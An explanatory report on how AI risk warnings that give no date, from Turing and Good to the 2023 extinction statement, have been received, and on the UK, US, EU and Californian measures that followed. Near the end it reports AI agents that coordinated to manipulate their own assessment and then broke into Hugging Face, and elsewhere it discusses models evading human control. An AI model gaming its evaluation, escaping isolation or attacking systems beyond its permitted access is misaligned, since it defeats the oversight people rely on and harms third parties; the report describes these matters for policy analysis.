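# How AI risk warnings without timelines are received and acted upon

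## What is a warning without a date, and which AI warnings are of this kind?

An *undated* warning names a hazard but gives no date, time window or probability per period. Many warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) are of this kind. Mathematicians warned about AI in the 1950s, and the heads of three leading AI companies signed a warning in 2023. The hazards in AI warnings range from machines that carry out badly stated orders too fast for anyone to stop them, through a general loss of human control, to human extinction. An undated warning gives a government or company that takes it seriously little help in deciding when to spend money, change a plan or pass a law.

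### The parts of a complete warning

People who warn the public of floods, fires and storms would call an undated warning incomplete. PreventionWeb's *Key elements of effective warnings*, a guide from the United Nations' disaster-reduction office, lists five parts of a warning: who is issuing it, the hazard and its expected effects, the location, guidance on what to do, and when the threat starts and ends. The location lets people work out whether the warning concerns them, and the time is meant partly to create urgency.

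Jeannette Sutton, who studies emergency alerts, uses nearly the same list. In slides for the European Emergency Number Association, Sutton (2025) adds population to location, to cover who is at risk as well as where. She also divides time into when the hazard will happen and when people should start to act. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) also asks for the magnitude of the impact and its likelihood.

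Most of this carries over to AI. The source is a scientist, a company or a list of signatories. Where the hazard is extinction, the population is everyone and location no longer applies. Sutton's division of time matters more here than it does for a storm, because a warner can say when to act without saying when the harm will come. Many AI warnings do only the first, as in "act now".

Time also affects what people do after they hear a warning. Sutton describes a sequence, taken from the researchers Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen, in which people understand the message, believe it, apply it to themselves and decide what to do. Along the way they engage in *milling*, which means checking the warning and talking it over with others. Unlike a storm due at six o'clock, an undated hazard sets no time limit on milling.

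### Four ways to treat time

AI warnings deal with the time of the harm in four ways.

- An *undated warning* leaves it out. The best-known example is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* of May 2023, a single sentence from a non-profit in San Francisco: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.
- A *conditional warning* has a condition where the date would go, for instance an ability that an AI system might gain. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California put the condition into the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
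- A *window forecast* attaches a probability to a period. The British statistician Irving John Good made one in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), a paper that later writers usually date to 1965, when he put the odds of such a machine within the twentieth century at better than even. Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic gave another in September 2026, when he put the risk of human extinction above 10% within a decade.
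- A *dated warning* says that the harm could come by or in a stated year. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, has human-level AI arriving in the year of its title, though its writers offered it as a plausible course of events and not as a confident prediction.

Phrases such as "soon" and "in the coming decades" do not give a time window, because they include no probability and no specific end point. A time limit on a precaution is also different from a date for the harm. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that in March 2023 more than 1,000 technologists and researchers asked for a six-month pause in developing the largest AI models. Six months was the length of the proposed pause, not an estimate of when harm would occur.

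### Warning lag and the grades of precaution

A *precaution* is a measure, taken before a harm occurs, that reduces its chance or size. The *warning lag* is the time between a public warning and a precaution. Its length depends heavily on which of three grades of precaution is counted. A precaution is *announced* when a government or company has promised it but not yet carried it out. It is *voluntary* when the government or company carries it out but remains free to stop. It is *binding* when a law or an enforceable agreement requires it. Suppose a warning leads a company to promise in one year to test its models for dangerous abilities. The company begins testing the next year and comes under a legal duty to test three years after that. The lag is different for each grade, so a critic and a defender of the company can cite different lags and both be accurate.

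The starting point for measuring the delay between a warning and a response is also open to argument. Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), in a timeline of early AI warnings, quotes a 1970 paper in which Good asked for an association to consider the effects of machines far cleverer than people, and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980. The earliest organised effort that the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) mentions is a panel on long-term AI futures that the main American association of AI researchers held in 2008 and 2009. The panel began 38 years after Good's paper and was hardly a precaution. Counting from the 2023 extinction statement would give a much shorter delay for whatever followed.

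The lag between a hurricane warning and the response can be compared with the lead time, which is the time between the warning and landfall. A twelve-hour lag is a failure if the storm was ten hours away. For an undated hazard, nobody knows the lead time until the harm occurs, so nobody can tell beforehand whether a five-year lag is too long.

### What the warnings said about time, 1951 to 2025

People gave undated warnings about machines before computers existed. In 1863, Samuel Butler, an English writer living in New Zealand, predicted that machines would hold supremacy over the world "in the course of ages".

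In 1951 Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, gave a conditional warning about AI on the radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) argued that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people would have to expect the machines to take control. He did not say when machine thinking would start, only that events would move quickly once it had.

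Turing did give a time horizon in his other text, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, which the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951, according to the date on the archive's copy, *A Transcript of Turing's Lecture* (1951). He thought it probable that by the end of the century a machine could answer typed questions so well that an examiner would find it extremely hard to tell it from a man. He also thought that the danger of machines surpassing people, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. He compared this with the possibility that pigs or rats might overtake humanity, which people expect to be millions of years off if it happens at all, and called the machine danger "remote but not astronomically remote". A listener could have built a research programme around the forecast of an ability in about fifty years, but it is hard to see what anyone could have done with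 a thousand-year horizon for the harm.

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, warned about automation without giving a date. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, Wiener (1960) reported that friends of his expected machines to play master chess in 10 to 25 years, but added that he was no chess expert and would not make such predictions himself. He argued that because machines act faster than people can follow, human criticism of what a machine is doing may arrive long after it could have helped. He warned that "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six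 months earlier. For Wiener, the time that mattered was before somebody switches the machine on, which he did not tie to a calendar date.

Irving John Good gave a timeline in his 1965 paper, which is extracted on organism.earth's page *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. He judged it "more probable than not that, within the twentieth century", someone would build an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This amounts to a probability above one half over 35 years. It is less clear whether the prediction is a warning. Good opened the paper by claiming that the survival of man depended on building the machine early, and he acknowledged the danger in a proviso that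 the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. By 1970 he was more careful about the odds, writing that even if the chance of an early arrival was small, the repercussions would be so enormous that it was not too soon to think about them.

Half a century later the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell put the case to newspaper readers in a 2014 article, The Independent's *Stephen Hawking*. The article places autonomous weapons in the near term, economic upheaval in the medium term, and machines beyond human control "looking further ahead", but gives no year for any of them. The four asked whether people would reply that they would leave the lights on if an alien civilisation announced that it would arrive in a few decades. The comparison suggests a horizon of a few decades for AI, but the article does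 not state one.

The open letter of the following January was milder. In it, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, asked for more research on making AI robust and beneficial while avoiding "potential pitfalls". CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, dates the letter to 11 January 2015. The signatories called the research timely but did not name the pitfalls or say when they might occur.

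The extinction statement of May 2023 warned of a very grave hazard in 22 words and contained almost nothing else. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The remarks on timing appeared in the Center for AI Safety's accompanying *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). There, the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, argued that it was "not too early" for guardrails and institutions and compared the moment with the years before the atomic bomb.

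Yudkowsky and Soares went furthest in defending warnings without dates. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on their book's website, they distinguish easy calls from hard calls. They treat the prediction that smarter-than-human AI would be lethal as an easy call, and the date of its development as a hard call that they do not claim they can make. Their precedent is the physicist Leo Szilard, who worked out the nuclear chain reaction early and warned the US government in 1939. He could not have told the government that the first bomb would be ready for testing in six years, though that information would have been very valuable.

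In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development could proceed safely and controllably. More than 700 people had signed at its launch on 22 October, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). A preamble notes that many AI companies aim to build such systems in the coming decade, but this describes the companies' plans and does not commit signatories to a forecast. In the launch release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, which the institute's website now dates to March 2026, Hardin (2026) went further and wrote that leading experts believe superintelligence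 is less than ten years away. As in 2023, the organisers put the timing in the accompanying text and left it out of the statement people signed.

Set side by side, the texts differ more in what they ask of the reader than in what they offer about time.

| Warning | Time of the harm | Guidance | Treatment of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, BBC talk, 1951 | Within a thousand years, if ever | None | Very wide window, with a condition |
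| Wiener, 1960 | None | Make sure the machine's purpose is the one people want | Conditional |
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine more likely than not by 2000 | Build it early, and keep it docile | Window |
| The Independent, 2014 | "Further ahead" | Ask what can improve the odds now | Undated |
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | None | Expand research | Undated |
| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | None | Treat as a global priority | Undated |
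| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | None in the demand | Prohibit until two conditions hold | Conditional |

### Why warners leave the date out

Yudkowsky and Soares say they give no date because they are uncertain, and they support this with the record of forecasters. In 2021, users of the prediction website Metaculus collectively expected the first truly general AI in 2049. A year later the estimate was 2037, and a year after that it was 2033. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI systems did so in July 2025. These figures show that AI forecasts have been unstable. They also show that the errors ran in one direction, which Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize less. Someone who has seen an estimate fall by sixteen years in two years has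 reason to guess a date earlier than the current estimate, and that guess is information about timing.

Part of the uncertainty is about which event to date. A discussion of the essay *Broad Timelines* considers a definition that anyone could check, the year in which AI systems could replace 99% of today's fully remote jobs. A forecaster who uses it ends up having to consider the last 1% of jobs, some of which may stay with humans for reasons of legal responsibility or personal relationships. The definition is easy to check but removed from the danger, so planners would need a second forecast to get from that year to what they want to know, such as the deadline for making AI systems safe.

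Another likely motive is fear of being wrong in public, though the evidence is indirect because none of the warners above admits to it. The forum post *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* collects dramatic and seemingly overconfident predictions from each stage of Yudkowsky's career, and treats them as evidence of how much weight his present estimates of AI risk deserve. (The writer later said that a second version would either drop the overall claim about deference or defend it more explicitly.) Yudkowsky and Soares know that a bad date can be remembered for a long time, since they quote a 1903 *New York Times* article that put powered flight one to ten million years away, about two months before the Wright brothers flew. In Good's case, however, a failed forecast did not discredit the mechanism behind it, at least among readers who already found the mechanism persuasive. The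 period he forecast ended in 2000 with no ultraintelligent machine, but the four scientists of 2014 still credited him with the idea of machines that repeatedly improve their own design, and left out his date.

A date would also put off some signatories. Hendrycks told Roose that the centre kept its statement short to unite experts who might disagree about specific risks or the steps against them, and that a menu of 30 interventions would have diluted the message. He was talking about risks and remedies, but it is natural to infer the same about dates, because a year in the text would have divided the same people. Some of the record fits this inference. The pause letter of March 2023, which made a specific demand, drew few signatures from the leading AI laboratories, whose chief executives signed the 22-word statement two months later. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, had signed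 the mild letter of 2015 but was not among the statement's signatories on the day of its release. His absence, though, may have had more to do with the word "extinction" than with length or timing.

Such texts are meant to show how many people share a concern. The preambles of 2023 and 2025 both mention creating "common knowledge" of a growing number of worried experts and public figures. Including a forecast would make that harder. But a finance ministry needs a forecast to choose between this year's budget and one five years away.

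### The objection that an undated claim cannot be tested

In an interview by the Future of Life Institute, Anthony Aguirre, one of the institute's founders, said first that a good prediction should be specific, well defined and unambiguous, so that people can check it once the appropriate time has passed. Undated warnings fail this standard. "AI will some day cause a catastrophe" gives no time at which to check it. A catastrophe would confirm the warning, but no number of years without one can refute it, so a warner does not earn trust by never being proved wrong.

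When a warning gives no time window, readers can learn almost nothing from experience in either direction, because they don't know how much a quiet period should change their estimate. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain harm will ever happen. One adviser says that if it does happen, there is a 50% chance it will happen within twenty years. Twenty quiet years should then lower the minister's estimate to one third (0.25 divided by 0.75). If another adviser puts the chance within those years at only 5%, the same quiet period lowers the estimate to about 49%. If an adviser gives no window, the minister can't choose between these estimates.

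A prediction with a time window can still be vague about probability. Good's "more probable than not" could mean 51% or 95%. Forecasters often grade a prediction by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Good's failed prediction scores 0.26 if he meant 51%, which is barely different from a coin toss, and 0.90 if he meant 95%. Nobody can now establish which he intended.

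Defenders of undated warnings can also reply that the extinction statement is a claim about priorities, which people accept or reject based on the reasons for it, not on whether something happens by a certain date. That reply is sound, but timing still matters. Someone certain that superintelligence was 300 years away would hardly ask governments to prohibit it this decade, so a demand for early action implies at least a rough belief about timing, and critics may fairly ask what that belief is. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to stating theirs when they say that there are perhaps ten more years, or perhaps a breakthrough tomorrow, and so "we need to be able to act from a position of uncertainty".

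Conditional warnings are easier to examine. A sceptic can ask whether machines are approaching the ability in question, and whether weaker systems already show the behaviour that the warner fears from stronger ones. But nobody can test whether the ability leads to catastrophe until somebody builds the machine. Yudkowsky argued in a 2017 essay that there would be no fire alarm for general AI. He and Soares think there is a strong chance that nobody will know the timing until it is too late for the international community to respond. If they are right, a government that waits for the decisive test will learn the result only when the harm occurs.

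## What have governments done about AI warnings that gave no date?

Several governments acted on AI risk within six months of the 2023 extinction statement, without waiting for a catastrophe. Britain founded an institute to test AI models, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI risk, and the US president ordered developers of the largest models to submit reports. Laws took longer. The EU, California and New York passed them, while Britain promised one but did not pass it. A new US president cancelled his predecessor's order. Most of the official texts do not mention the public warnings, so it is hard to tell how much the warnings influenced them.

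### Britain's institute and the Bletchley Declaration

The British case is the easiest to trace because the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the warning. He already knew about the concern when the warning came out. The UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May 2023, six days before the warning. According to a comment under the forum post *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI*, their joint account of the meeting listed risks from disinformation to "existential threats".

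After the statement came out, Sunak shared it online and told the public that the government was "looking very carefully at this" (STV News, *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*). His policy did not change at once. A white paper in March had left AI to each industry's existing regulators, and the day after the statement, Hayward's *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (2023) called the government "keenly light touch". When an audience at London Tech Week in June asked Sunak whether the risk was existential, he spoke first of jobs and misuse, and then of risks that "some would call existential" (The Independent, *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*).

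The first new measure came on 26 October, when Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, announced an AI Safety Institute (AISI) to examine and test new models. He read out the extinction statement and added that this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now". He argued that leaders had to act because so many of the biggest developers were themselves giving the warning, but he refused to "rush to regulate", asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something nobody yet fully understood.

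An institute of this kind suits an undated warning, since it can look for signs that the danger is getting closer. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's mission is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from unexpected advances. Officials planned tests for loss of control, including whether AI systems could help to create more powerful ones, but gave the institute no power to act on the results. It was not a regulator, would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model, and would rely on companies to share information voluntarily.

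In a letter of 2 November, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, described the body as a more permanent form of an existing taskforce, in which the government had already invested £100 million (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). Donelan also wrote the foreword to the founding paper. She quoted Good's remark that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously, but she began with the release of ChatGPT, which she called "a Sputnik moment for humanity".

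Sunak's other measure was a summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments including those of the United States and China recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They gave no date, did not mention extinction and cited no outside warning. They accepted no binding duty, but resolved to cooperate on research and meet again in 2024, and encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

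The declaration led to some work. The UK Parliament published a ministerial statement listing a scientific report on frontier AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, among the results. Six months later, 25 prominent AI researchers and other academics judged the response far too small. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* summarises their argument that AI might outperform people across many critical fields "within the current decade or the next", and that governments had taken no steps to match that possibility.

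### Britain's unkept promise and the new name

The Labour party won the 2024 election with a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* criticises the government for still not having introduced a bill more than a year later, and attributes the delay to competing priorities. By December 2025 the government had still only announced the regulation, despite a campaign for it by more than 100 members of both houses of Parliament.

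In February 2025 the government renamed AISI the AI Security Institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", which sounded like a retreat from the warnings of 2023, but he also called the loss of control of advanced AI catastrophic and something to avoid "at all costs". Ten days later Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that the institute would not work on freedom of speech or on bias, which had been part of its original programme. After the renaming, the institute kept its research into how AI could undermine human control, the work closest to the extinction statement.

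### The US order of October 2023

In July 2023, the White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, including one to test their models before release. President Joe Biden then issued Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. In the sections on purpose and principles, Biden named no outside warning and gave the "rapid speed at which AI capabilities are advancing" as the reason for the United States to lead.

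The order went further than anything agreed at Bletchley. It told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports, within 90 days and under the Defense Production Act, from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". The definition covers large, general models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, for example by making biological weapons easier to acquire or by evading human control through deception. Companies had to report:

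- their plans for training such models
- how they protected the model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work
- the results of tests in which people deliberately looked for dangerous behaviour, including any ability of the model to replicate itself

Until officials set a better threshold, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. Biden dealt with the missing date by tying the duty to the amount of computation used in training, which a company can measure before anyone knows whether the model is dangerous.

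The duty lasted less than 15 months. President Donald Trump revoked the order, along with its testing and reporting requirements, in January 2025, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*. The order had arrived faster than the other measures, but it was also the easiest to remove, because a president can cancel a predecessor's order without a vote in Congress.

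### The EU AI Act

The European Commission had already published a draft AI Act in April 2021. The draft dealt with specific uses of AI and had no rules for general-purpose models of the kind behind ChatGPT. Twelve members of the European Parliament, including the two in charge of the bill, promised in an open letter to add such rules. MLex's *EU lawmakers call for international rules on 'very powerful' AI systems* (2023) dates the letter to 17 April 2023.

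*A call to action on very powerful AI* (European Parliament, 2023) contains the clearest link between a public AI warning and a binding law. Its signatories noted the call for a six-month pause, published the month before, but did not take up the pause itself. They shared some of the call's concerns and accepted that AI needed significant political attention, but disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements". They also gave a separate reason for thinking again, that powerful AI had recently reached the public and had improved very quickly. The letter came six weeks before the extinction statement, so that statement cannot have prompted it.

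According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, the EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions on general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025. The strictest duties are for models with "systemic risk". Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114* reproduces the Act's explanatory paragraph on these duties, which require providers to evaluate such a model before first putting it on the market, attack it themselves to find its weaknesses, and protect it against theft and tampering. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply.

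The European Commission's *Recital 110* lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among its risks, the same words as in the Bletchley declaration. The legislators attributed the list to "international approaches" and added models that copy themselves or train other models. Judging by the wording, an undated warning from a summit with no legal force helped to describe the risks in a binding law nine months later.

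The duties were only weakly enforceable for the first year, because the Commission did not gain its enforcement powers over these models until 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that month, in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Two California bills, one year apart

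Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed one bill on catastrophic AI risk on 29 September 2024 and signed another on 29 September 2025. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both. Because the governor and the author were the same, comparing the bills can help show what made a precaution acceptable.

The first bill, SB 1047, split the people who had signed or supported warnings. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI among its opponents, and Anthropic and Elon Musk as cautious supporters. Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill* quotes a clause that required developers, before they started training a model, to be able to shut it down fully. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that developers would have had to send their safety plans to the state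 attorney general, who could have held the developers liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". But he wrote that a California law "must be based on empirical evidence and science", and he would not settle for one that lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Such an analysis would show where the technology is heading and how fast, which is close to what an undated warning leaves out. Newsom contrasted the bill with more than a dozen others he had signed in the previous 30 days, all on "specific, known risks".

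His second objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" if smaller, specialised models turned out to be just as dangerous. The bill also ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting.

The second bill, SB 53, became the first law of its kind in the United States, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The state senate gave it final approval by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains the full text.

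| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| When duties begin | Before training | Mostly at publication of a safety framework and at each model's release |
| Safety plan | Sent to the attorney general | Written by the developer, published, and then binding on the developer |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down fully | No such duty |
| Penalties | Liability for harm or imminent threats | Up to $1 million per violation, mainly for failures to publish, report or follow the framework |
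| Who is covered | Developers of large models and those who supply the computing power | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year |
| State body | A new Board of Frontier Models | The existing Office of Emergency Services |

In one respect, the two bills are closer than the table suggests. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that SB 1047 mostly required a company to have a safety policy, tell the state what it was and follow it. SB 53 kept that core but dropped the duties before training, the shutdown requirement and the attorney general's power to pursue a developer over a threatened harm.

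SB 53 also makes companies produce the kind of evidence that Newsom had found missing. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who assess such risks if they report a serious danger. From 2027 the state will publish anonymised summaries of incidents and review each year whether the law's definitions still fit the technology.

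The law gives no date for the hazard itself. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or evaded control. Legislators justified the law with a report that Newsom had commissioned from experts, testimony about recent advances, and the safety frameworks that leading companies had already adopted voluntarily, but they did not cite the extinction statement.

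Better evidence may have helped persuade Newsom to sign SB 53, but the bill was also weaker and much cheaper for companies than the earlier one, and two bills are too few to separate these causes. He signed it even though his objection about large models applied at least as strongly to SB 53, which kept a threshold for computing power and added one for revenue. A fine of $1 million under the new law is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer large enough to face it.

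### New York, and the federal push against state laws

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Like SB 53, it requires developers of the most capable models to have safety frameworks and sets penalties for noncompliance.

Both laws then faced federal pressure. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* describes a December 2025 order on pre-emption, by which federal law overrides state law. On 20 March 2026 the Trump administration published a policy framework that urged Congress to pre-empt state AI laws. In early June, according to the law firm Pillsbury, members of both parties circulated a draft that would temporarily pre-empt certain state AI laws. SB 53 remained in effect because neither an executive order nor a framework can repeal a state law. However, under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply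 where federal law pre-empts it.

### The US order of June 2026

Trump then signed his own order, Executive Order 14409, dated 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It directs officials to design a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order rules out using the scheme to create a licence or permit for new models.

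The text mentions no public warning. An analysis on the legal site Mondaq identifies the catalyst as new models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, that could find and exploit serious software flaws at scale without human help. The evidence of danger was much more specific than in 2023, yet the measure was weaker. Biden had required reports on abilities that models might gain, while Trump asked for voluntary access to models that already had them. The difference probably reflects the two presidents' views of regulation more than the quality of the warning.

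Industry also had a say in the executive order. Trump had planned to sign it on 21 May but postponed. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reports that the delay followed calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology leaders, and that the earlier version was broader. But Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the two versions nearly identical. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, officials finished the framework by August but kept it confidential, so outsiders could not see what they asked of companies.

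### How long each government took

Each lag in the table runs from 30 May 2023, the day of the extinction statement. The table covers measures aimed at the most capable models and leaves out meetings and studies. It counts the August 2024 agreements, in which OpenAI and Anthropic let a federal institute test their models before release, as the first voluntary US measure.

| | First announced | First voluntary | First binding | Position in June 2026 |
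|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AISI, October 2023: 5 months | AISI starts work, November 2023: 5 months | None after 30 months (December 2025) | AISI renamed |
| US (federal) | Company promises, July 2023: 2 months | Testing agreements, August 2024: 15 months | Biden's order, October 2023: 5 months | Order revoked; new voluntary scheme |
| EU | Legislators' letter, April 2023: 6 weeks before the statement | Code of practice, July 2025: 25 months | AI Act in force, August 2024: 14 months; model duties apply, August 2025: 26 months | In force; enforcement powers due at 38 months |
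| California | Newsom's promise of guardrails, September 2024: 16 months | None by the state | SB 53 signed, September 2025: 28 months; in effect at 31 months | In force; pre-emption proposed |

All four governments in the table responded to the 2023 warning, and three of them adopted something binding within 28 months. A student's column in The Progressive, a US magazine, claimed in 2026 that the warning, "far from being heeded", had been "shunted aside". That is wrong if it means governments did nothing. The column also describes SB 53 and the RAISE Act as proposed bills, when both were already law.

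The claim is stronger if heeding the warning means giving the risk of extinction the priority the signatories asked for. According to the column, California companies must report a catastrophe, but no state body has the authority to shut the system down. Spending was also small. In May 2024, the 25 researchers compared the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget of $10 million with the $6.7 billion of the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines and much of the food supply. The institute was new and the FDA is old and very large, but $10 million a year is hard to call a global priority.

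The lags cannot show that the statement caused any of the measures. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the rapid improvement of such systems alarmed both the people who wrote warnings and the people who wrote laws, so the laws could have followed the warnings without being caused by them. The EU entry is the clearest example, since the promise came before the statement. There is also no comparison group, because every government in the table heard the same warnings at about the same time.

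Officials' own words are better evidence of a warning's influence than the order of events. The European legislators discussed the pause letter, and Sunak quoted the extinction statement and gave the developers' warnings as a reason to act. But a politician can quote a warning to support an existing plan, and Sunak's taskforce was at work before his speech. Officials can also be influenced by a warning they never mention. Biden's order and SB 53 both cover models that escape human control, a danger the warners had publicised for years, but both texts give advances in the technology as the reason for acting.

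## Do governments act on the warning or only after an incident?

Governments have acted on AI warnings both before and after serious incidents. They took the 2023 measures before any AI system was known to have escaped a test and attacked another company. That happened in July 2026. In the following months, safety researchers gave dates for the harms they feared, and an attacker apparently used AI against a British ministry. The White House responded with voluntary commitments from six companies, and the British prime minister responded with a new committee and a plan for an international agreement. Neither response imposed a binding duty on AI developers.

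### Focusing events and policy windows

A *focusing event* is a sudden, visible harm or near miss that puts a problem on the political agenda. The political scientist Thomas Birkland, who developed the idea in *After Disaster* (1997), added that such events are rare, that the harm falls on an identifiable place or group, and that the public learns of it at about the same time as officials. One of his cases is the Exxon Valdez oil spill off Alaska in March 1989. Congress had argued over oil-spill laws for more than a decade, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990, 17 months after the spill.

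John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) helps explain why the oil law could follow so quickly. Kingdon argued that problems, proposals and political conditions develop largely independently, and that a new policy becomes likely when somebody connects them during a *policy window*, a short period in which officials are ready to act. A disaster can open a window, but so can a change of government or a fixed date in the political calendar. The window closes when attention moves on or when officials feel they have dealt with the problem, even if they did little.

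If Kingdon is right, earlier warnings may have been useful even when a law passes after an accident. The people who gave them may have written the proposal that officials took up once the accident created an opportunity to act.

### From the Hugging Face break-in to the White House accord

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to a later official letter cited in ai-monitor's German blog post *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated for five days to manipulate their own assessment, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI noticed only when Hugging Face reported the break-in. Anthropic, Meta and Google later reported hacking incidents involving their own models, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts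 Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*.

The break-in meets most of Birkland's conditions, but it directly harmed only one technology company. In Britain it first led to questions from Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. She wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on 4 September to ask whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering new legal requirements (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

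Four days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and gave a warning with a timeline. He wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of ...". On 9 September his former colleague Evan Hubinger replied with the estimate of more than 10% within ten years. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for *alignment* (making an AI system's aims match what people want) that would work for superintelligence.

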